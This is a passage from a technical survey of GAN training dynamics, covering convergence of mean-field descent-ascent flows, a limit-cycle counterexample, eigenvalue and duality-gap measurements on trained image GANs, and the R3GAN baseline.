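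On CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, mixtures with more than five generators and more than two discriminators trained as fast as an ordinary GAN, and each generator specialised in some of the images. Adding reweighting to movement improved the results only slightly. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues concede that the method cannot scale to populations large enough to approximate the infinite-N limit that their theory describes.

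### The question of 2024

Wang and Chizat (2024), in *Open problem*, asked whether the flow converges for every smooth V on a torus and every ε > 0 when both players learn at the same speed. Convergence had already been proved for large ε. F is strictly convex-concave and satisfies a version of the two-sided PL condition suited to moving probability. Cai, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm*, proved exponential convergence if V itself is strongly convex-concave in the weights. Other proofs apply to modified flows. In *Symmetric Mean-field Langevin Dynamics for Distributional Minimax Problems*, for example, each player follows a weighted average of past gradients.

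The game V = xy gives a reason for doubt. Let m be the mean of the copies of x and n the mean of the copies of y. Every copy of x feels the same force −n, and every copy of y feels the same force m, so

dm/dt = −n,  dn/dt = m

The means circle forever, however strong the noise. This does not settle the question, because on an unbounded line the noise spreads the copies out without limit and F has no equilibrium. A counterexample needs extra forces that keep the copies in a bounded region without stopping the rotation.

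### A game in which the distributions keep circling

In 2026, Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien, in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*, found a counterexample:

f(x, y) = αxy − x²/2 + x⁴/12 + y²/2 − y⁴/12

Here x minimises f, y maximises it, and α ≥ 1 sets the strength of the coupling. Without the coupling, the terms in x have a minimum of −0.75 at x = ±√3 and a local maximum of 0 between these two points. The terms in y have the same form with the opposite sign.

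Suppose first that there is no noise and that all copies of each player sit at a single point, m for x and n for y. Then

dm/dt = −αn + m − m³/3,  dn/dt = αm + n − n³/3

For the squared radius r² = m² + n², the coupling terms cancel:

d(r²)/dt = 2r² − (2/3)(m⁴ + n⁴)

The sum m⁴ + n⁴ lies between r⁴/2 and r⁴. The right-hand side is therefore at least 2r²(1 − r²/3), which is positive when r² is below 3, and at most r²(2 − r²/3), which is negative when r² is above 6. Every trajectory that does not start at the origin is drawn towards the ring where r² is between 3 and 6. In the ring, the angle increases at a rate within ½ of α, so the ring has no rest points. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a trajectory in the plane that stays in a bounded region without rest points must approach a closed orbit, so the players converge to a limit cycle. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien also prove that there is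 only one such cycle.

For large α, a turn takes about 2π/α units of time, too short for the radius to change much. Over one turn, m⁴ + n⁴ averages ¾r⁴, so d(r²)/dt averages 2r² − r⁴/2. This is zero at r = 2, so the cycle is almost a circle of radius 2.

With noise, the copies of each player form a cluster, and the cycle survives if the cluster stays small. Write a copy of x as m + u, where u is its deviation from the mean. The force −αn acts equally on all copies and drops out of the equation for u. To first order, what remains is

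du = (1 − m²)u dt + √(2ε) dB

Deviations grow while m is between −1 and 1, and shrink outside that range. Since r² is at least 3 on the cycle, m² averages at least 3/2 over a turn, and close to 2 for large α. Deviations therefore shrink on average, at a rate of about 1, and the noise keeps their variance at about ε. For ε = 0.01, the cluster has a standard deviation of about 0.1 and travels round a circle of radius 2.

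The proof follows the clusters one turn at a time. They cannot spread much during one short turn, and by its end they have contracted enough to offset the noise. Their spread slightly disturbs the motion of the means, but the cycle corrects the disturbance because it attracts nearby trajectories. So if the copies start on the cycle or in a tight cluster near it, they stay close to a point that circles forever, provided α is large enough and ε is small enough.

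The theorem gives no explicit thresholds for α and ε. In simulations with 500 copies per player and α = 1.5, the copies kept circling for ε = 0.25 but settled for ε = 0.5, which suggests that the coupling need not be very strong. The counterexample is on the plane, whereas Wang and Chizat asked about a torus. *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent—ascent and associated particle system* (Seo, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the argument carries over to the torus once f is made periodic.

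### Mixing weights and moving them

F has an equilibrium in this game. By symmetry both means are zero there, so the coupling vanishes, and each player has a density proportional to e^((x²/2 − x⁴/12)/ε), with y in place of x for the maximiser. The density peaks at ±√3, where for ε = 0.25 it is about 20 times as high as at 0. Reweighting would reach this equilibrium at a rate of at least ε from any start with finite divergence. To reach it by movement alone, a tight cluster would have to split between the two peaks, but on the cycle the forces keep pulling it together.

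The convexity of F does not prevent this because it is convexity along mixtures. Without the coupling and the entropy, the objective is −0.75 when all copies of x are at −√3, when all are at √3, and for every mixture of these two distributions. But if the copies move from one well to the other, the objective rises to 0 on the way. Wang and Chizat (2026), in *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, call convexity along mixtures linear convexity and distinguish it from displacement convexity, which is convexity along paths that move probability. F is always linearly convex-concave, but whether it is displacement convex-concave depends on V. Mixing densities differs from moving samples in the same way, except that here whole networks take the place of samples.

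For a single player, linear convexity can be enough for convergence. Earlier work that Wang and Chizat cite shows that, with noise and a suitable condition on the distributions involved, the flow converges to the minimum from any starting point. The objective keeps falling along the flow, and noise lets copies cross humps. In a game, no single objective has to fall, so this argument fails.

The counterexample rules out a proof that relies only on the noise and the convex-concave structure of F. It has no data or networks, and each player controls a single number, so it does not show that a mixture of image GANs would cycle.

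### What still converges

Seo and colleagues proved that, for every smooth V on a torus, the flow converges exponentially in Wasserstein distance if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. Since μ⋆ minimises F against ν⋆, moving its probability slightly cannot lower F, and the noise ensures that F rises in proportion to the squared distance moved. Similarly, moving the probability of the discriminator's distribution ν⋆ slightly lowers F in proportion to the squared distance. Near the equilibrium, F is therefore convex-concave for small movements too, and the distance argument applies again.

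Wang and Chizat's 2026 paper proves a similar result with an explicit rate, which depends on how quickly noisy copies spread through μ⋆ and ν⋆. In Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien's game, the copies must cross the hump between the wells to spread. By the standard estimate for such crossings, the guaranteed rate is about 0.45e^(−0.75/ε) for small ε, or about 10⁻⁷ for ε = 0.05.

That paper measures closeness by the χ² divergence, which is infinite for any finite set of copies. Seo and colleagues use Wasserstein distance, so they can also treat N copies directly. If the copies start near the equilibrium, they stay near it for a time that grows exponentially with N, up to an error that shrinks as N grows. Random fluctuations eventually carry any finite set away. If the game also has an attracting cycle, nobody knows what share of the time the copies spend near it in the long run.

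*Two-Scale Gradient Descent Ascent Dynamics Finds Mixed Nash Equilibria of Continuous Games* (Lu, 2022) proves exponential convergence from almost any start, without assuming that V is convex or concave, provided one player learns sufficiently faster than the other. If the discriminator is the fast player, the generator's distribution approximately descends the maximum of F over ν. This maximum is convex along mixtures, for the same reason that C is convex in the 2014 proof, so the problem is close to the single-player case. Lu's measure of progress has the same two parts as Yang and colleagues' measure for the two-sided PL condition.

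The required ratio of speeds is proportional to 1/(ε²λ), and the guaranteed rate of convergence is proportional to ελ. If V lies between −M and M, the constant λ can be as small as about e^(−M/ε). For M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the smallest λ gives a ratio of about 2 million and a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, leaving aside other constants. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' bound requires an ε of 10⁻⁸ for a million weights. With M still 1, λ could then be as small as e^(−100,000,000), so the two theorems together give no practical guarantee for a network of that size.

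Lu also proved that if ε falls in inverse proportion to the logarithm of time, the flow approaches an equilibrium of the original game, which has no entropy term. On this schedule, ε takes until about time 1,000,000 to fall to half its value at time 1,000.

An and Lu (2025), in *Convergence of two-timescale gradient descent ascent dynamics*, cover moderate ratios of speeds, including equal speeds. They allow V to be non-convex and non-concave in a limited region if V is strongly convex-concave outside that region, and they prove exponential convergence under a further condition linking the ratio, the shape of V and the strength of the noise. Some such condition is necessary, because the players in Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien's game still circle with equal speeds and little noise, even though the fourth-power terms also provide strong curvature at large distances.

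## Measurements on trained image GANs

The circling games in the earlier sections have only a few variables each. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) looked for rotation in trained networks and checked whether training had ended at a local equilibrium. They trained a WGAN-GP and a GAN with the non-saturating loss (the alternative generator objective of 2014) on each of three data sets: 10,000 numbers drawn from two Gaussians, the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

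### Rotation along a straight path

A flow in millions of dimensions cannot be plotted, so Berard and colleagues examine it along a straight line through weight space, from the random starting weights to the trained ones and a little beyond. At each point they compute the direction in which a gradient step would move both players' weights. The path-angle plot shows the cosine of the angle between this direction and the line.

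A two-variable example shows how to read the plot. Suppose the true rest point is a small distance e from the trained weights, at right angles to the line. Let s be the position along the line, with s = 0 at the trained weights. If the flow heads straight for the rest point, the cosine is −s/√(s² + e²), which switches from 1 to −1 near s = 0. If the flow only circles the rest point, the cosine is ±e/√(s² + e²), which is close to zero except for a bump of height 1 at s = 0. A spiral produces both a bump and a change of sign.

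Every GAN in the study had a bump, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the bump came with a change of sign. But a bump alone does not prove rotation, because ordinary minimisation can also produce one when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. For example, the loss (x + 2y)² + y² has its minimum at the origin. Along the line from (−1, 0.01) to (0, 0.01), the cosine starts at about 0.45 and climbs to 1 at x = −0.025, just before it changes sign.

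The eigenvalues of the Jacobian are better evidence of rotation. The matrix is too large to store, but automatic differentiation can compute its product with any vector. A standard iterative method can find the largest eigenvalues from these products alone. For almost all the GANs, some of these eigenvalues had large imaginary parts, which shows that the training dynamics do rotate.

With the non-saturating loss, the eigenvalues lay close to the imaginary axis, so damping was weak. With WGAN-GP, they lay further to the stable side. This order is reversed in the one-point Dirac-GAN, where the non-saturating loss converges slowly and WGAN-GP never settles. The Dirac-GAN thus correctly predicted rotation in image GANs, but not which loss would damp it better.

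The results also depended on the optimiser. On the two Gaussians, full-batch gradient descent did not settle, while full-batch extragradient reached small gradients, as expected from the game V = xy. On the images, Adam sometimes ended at unstable points, so Berard and colleagues based their main results on a version of Adam with an extragradient step.

### Stable points where the generator could still improve

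At the end of training, the gradients of both the generator and the discriminator were small, and most of the end points appeared to be stable. The test covered only the largest eigenvalues, so it could have missed a small unstable one. At least one end point was clearly unstable, yet that GAN performed about as well as the others.

To test for a local equilibrium, Berard and colleagues held one player fixed and computed the largest eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of the other player's loss. They didn't need every eigenvalue, because a single clearly negative one means that the player could lower its own loss by changing its parameters. The generator had negative eigenvalues in every case, and the discriminator also had them with the non-saturating loss on CIFAR-10.

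A point can be stable without being an equilibrium if one player's reaction holds the other in place. In the game V = xy − x²/2 − μy²/2, for example, x could gain by moving if y stayed still, but a fast enough y pulls x back. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a saddle, which rolls off if the saddle is fixed but stays near the centre if the saddle rotates fast enough.

*On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* supports this finding with a different GAN, trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes over the data. When only the generator continued to train, its loss fell while its images got worse, much as in the frozen-discriminator tests in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*. The matrix of second derivatives of the generator's loss again had both positive and negative eigenvalues.

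These measurements also limit what the local convergence theorems can explain. At the equilibrium that Mescheder and colleagues analyse, the discriminator is flat on and around the data, so the second derivatives of the generator's loss are all zero. Large eigenvalues of either sign mean that training stopped somewhere else. The generators still produced good images, so reaching an equilibrium does not seem necessary for good image quality.

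### Learning when the divergence has no gradient

People also often use the 2014 proof to explain how training makes progress. In this explanation, a nearly optimal discriminator lets each generator step reduce the JSD. Fedus, Rosca, Goodfellow and colleagues tested it in *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017), using data for which the JSD has no useful gradient.

In the first experiment, the data follow a Gaussian along a straight line in a high-dimensional space. The generator, G(z) = zW + b, also puts its samples on a line. Unless the two lines coincide, real and generated samples practically never overlap, and the JSD stays at log 2 however close the lines are, so a generator trained by gradient descent on the JSD would never move. Arjovsky and colleagues had used two parallel lines as a thought experiment to argue that ordinary GANs are unsuitable for such data.

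Fedus and colleagues ran the experiment with the non-saturating loss, a discriminator with one hidden layer, and five discriminator steps per generator step. The generator's line moved onto the data line, even when the two started parallel. With a fixed learning rate, however, the average fit over 1,000 runs per setting could get worse as the number of dimensions grew.

The non-saturating generator loss is one reason for the success. Suppose the data are standard normal and the generated samples are normal with mean 10 and the same variance. The optimal discriminator's raw score is then 50 − 10x, whose slope is −10 everywhere. At x = 10, the discriminator gives a sample a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²² of being real. The original generator loss multiplies the slope by this probability, so the gradient at the sample has a magnitude of about 2 × 10⁻²¹. The non-saturating loss multiplies the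 slope by one minus the probability, which gives a magnitude of about 10.

The other reason is that a small discriminator network has a slope in the empty space between the lines, where the 2014 theory leaves the discriminator undefined. The experiments by Fedus and colleagues do not separate the two reasons, because they all used the non-saturating loss.

None of this contradicts the 2014 proof. If the generator could change its density directly, shifting probability onto the data line would immediately lower the JSD. The prediction of failure comes from combining the proof's optimal discriminator with samples that have to move. In real training, the samples have to move, but the discriminator is not optimal. The JSD therefore identifies the equilibrium but is a poor predictor of whether a particular GAN will reach it.

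Training the discriminator closer to its optimum did not help either. The fit was worse with 100 discriminator steps per generator step than with 1, 5 or 10. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* reports a similar pattern for a WGAN on MNIST, where image quality fell as the number of discriminator steps rose towards 10. Those runs all lasted 20 passes over the data, so the runs with more discriminator steps had fewer generator steps, which may explain part of the decline.

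Fedus and colleagues then added two slope penalties, which other researchers had designed for different losses, to the non-saturating GAN. One was the WGAN-GP penalty, which was justified using the Wasserstein distance. Both penalties made the GAN more stable and less sensitive to its settings, on the lines as well as on coloured digits, faces and CIFAR-10. With one discriminator step per generator step, the penalised GANs performed about as well as WGAN-GP with five. The benefit therefore does not depend on using the Wasserstein distance. The theory of zero-centred penalties does not explain it either, since both penalties push the slope towards 1.

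### How much each player could gain alone

Eigenvalues reveal whether a player could improve by a small move, but not by how much it could improve in total. The duality gap measures the total:

DG(θ, φ) = max over φ′ of V(θ, φ′) − min over θ′ of V(θ′, φ)

*A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs* (Grnarova, Levy and colleagues, 2018) proposed the duality gap as a measure of progress that needs neither labels nor a pretrained network. The gap is never negative, and it is zero if and only if the GAN is at an equilibrium.

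They proved that in function space the gap is at least as large as the JSD, or twice the JSD with V as defined here. The gap's first term is −log 4 + 2 JSD, and its second is at most −log 4, because no discriminator can do better than that against a generator that matches the data. The bound can fail with networks because, as Arora and colleagues showed, a discriminator with too few weights may miss a large difference between the distributions. The gap can then be small while the JSD is large.

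To estimate the gap, Grnarova and colleagues copy both networks and train each copy for a fixed number of steps against a frozen opponent. They split the data into three parts, one for training the GAN, one for training the copies and one for computing the gap, so that overfitting does not bias the result.

The table gives published estimates for four GANs on CIFAR-10. Spectral normalisation limits how far each layer of the discriminator can stretch its input. The last two columns, calculated from the published estimates of the gap and its first term, split the gap at −1.39, the value of V at the 2014 equilibrium.

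| GAN | FID | Duality gap | Best discriminator's gain above −1.39 | Best generator's gain below −1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating | 28.65 | 2.36 | 0.32 | 2.04 |
| With spectral normalisation | 22.25 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| With spectral normalisation and a slope penalty | 23.46 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| WGAN-GP | 72.23 | 4.53 | 1.19 | 3.34 |

The gap ranks the four GANs in the same order as the FID. In each, the larger part of the gap comes from a discriminator that a retrained generator could exploit. That part is hard to interpret for WGAN-GP, because its discriminator was trained for a different value function. Regularising the discriminator of the non-saturating GAN reduced the gap by a factor of about ten but improved the FID by only about a fifth.

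These estimates can be far too low. In the Dirac-GAN, suppose the generator is exactly at the data and the discriminator's slope is 0.01. The generator could lower V without limit by moving farther away, so the true gap is infinite. But 400 gradient steps of size 0.01 would move it by only about 0.02 and lower V by about 0.0001.

*On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues, 2020) identifies a second problem, which arises when training has stopped at a point where both gradients vanish. The copies start there too and never move, so the estimate is zero whether or not the point is an equilibrium. A discriminator whose weights are all zero would give an estimate of zero with any generator. In the paper's experiments on MNIST, the estimate settled near zero even for GANs that had diverged.

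The remedy is to add random noise to the copies' weights before training them. With this change, the estimate stayed well above zero for diverged GANs and close to zero for converged ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA faces. However, the recommended noise is large, about the same size as the spread of the network's own weights. In a test on a ring of Gaussians, larger noise also raised the estimate for a GAN that had converged.

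Researchers disagree about how well the gap tracks image quality. Grnarova and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 with the FID during training on CIFAR-10 with spectral normalisation, but only 0.32 without regularisation. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* reports correlations of 0.85 on MNIST, 0.21 on CIFAR-10 and 0.26 on CelebA for a WGAN with clipped weights.

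That paper's proposed replacement lets the discriminator react when the generator moves, as in a proximal equilibrium. With this change, the correlations rose to 0.96, 0.74 and 0.70, and the new gap fell close to zero by the end of training. It stayed there for values of λ, which restricts the reaction, from 0.01 to 1. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the gap rose sharply once λ passed about 10. On MNIST it did so only at about 10,000, so the MNIST GAN was probably much closer to an ordinary equilibrium. The 2014 idea of a solution therefore fits worst for the kinds of images on which GANs are most useful.

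### A modern GAN built on a local theorem

In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline*, Huang and colleagues chose a loss for its theoretical properties and then rebuilt the networks around it. The loss combines pairing with two slope penalties, R₁ on real images and R₂ on generated ones. Pairing is meant to prevent the bad minima that Sun and colleagues counted, and the penalties give local convergence.

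Their experiment on StackedMNIST, with its 1,000 kinds of image, separates the effects of pairing and penalties:

| Loss | Penalties | Kinds generated | KL divergence from equal frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | R₁ | training diverged | – |
| Paired | R₁ | training diverged | – |
| Standard | R₁ and R₂ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired | R₁ and R₂ | 1,000 | 0.078 |

The second penalty kept training stable, and pairing made the generator produce every kind of image. The local theorem predicts neither effect because it describes only weights near a solution. In the runs that diverged, the discriminator's slope at generated images exploded. Early in training, generated images are far from real ones, so a penalty at the real images has little influence on the slope at the generated ones. The generator's full coverage agrees with Sun and colleagues' landscape theorem, although that theorem assumes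 fixed pairs and an optimal discriminator.

Huang and colleagues then took StyleGAN2, an established GAN for faces, removed its special features, and added their changes in stages. They trained every version on the same number of real faces, at 256 by 256 pixels, with networks of similar size.

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| StyleGAN2 without its special features | 12.46 |
| With the paired loss and both penalties | 11.65 |
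| With residual networks for both players | 9.95 |
| With wider, grouped convolutions | 7.05 |

The FID fell by 5.41 points from the stripped version to the final one. The new loss accounts for 0.81 points and the new architecture for 4.60, or 85%. This split probably understates the importance of stability, because the stripped version already had the R₁ penalty, without which, according to Huang and colleagues, training often fails. They also argue that only a stable loss made the new architecture possible. But they added the changes in a single order, so the table does not show how the new networks would have performed with the old loss.

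With longer training and tuned settings, the final model, R3GAN, reached an FID of 2.75 on the faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels it reached 2.09, slightly better than the 2.23 of EDM, a diffusion model that runs its network 79 times per image, while R3GAN runs its network once. R3GAN's recall on ImageNet, which estimates how much of the variety of real images a generator covers, was 0.59, lower than the roughly 0.63 that many diffusion models reach. On StackedMNIST it again covered all 1,000 kinds of image, with a KL divergence of 0.029, while StyleGAN2 covered 940, with a divergence of 0.42.

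The theorem gives no recipe for early training, and Huang and colleagues found one by experiment. They start with a large penalty and reduce it gradually, reasoning that strong smoothing helps while the two distributions are far apart. They use separate schedules for the learning rate and Adam's average of squared gradients. They also turn off Adam's momentum, which fits Feng and colleagues' later result that momentum makes convergence harder when rotation dominates.

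### Stability in larger and newer systems

Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on ImageNet above 64 by 64 pixels or on text-to-image generation. Later in 2025, Hyun and colleagues reached larger scales. They used transformers that generate a compressed representation of the image, and they adjusted the learning rate to the networks' width. At this scale, too, stability depended on both the step size and the form of the loss.

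*Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) also uses the 2025 loss, with both penalties, but for a GAN that predicts an agent's future states rather than images. The "real" samples come partly from the model's own current predictions, so the target distribution changes during training. The local theorem assumes a fixed data distribution and therefore does not apply. The penalty strength again needed a schedule, falling from 0.05 to 0.005 during training.
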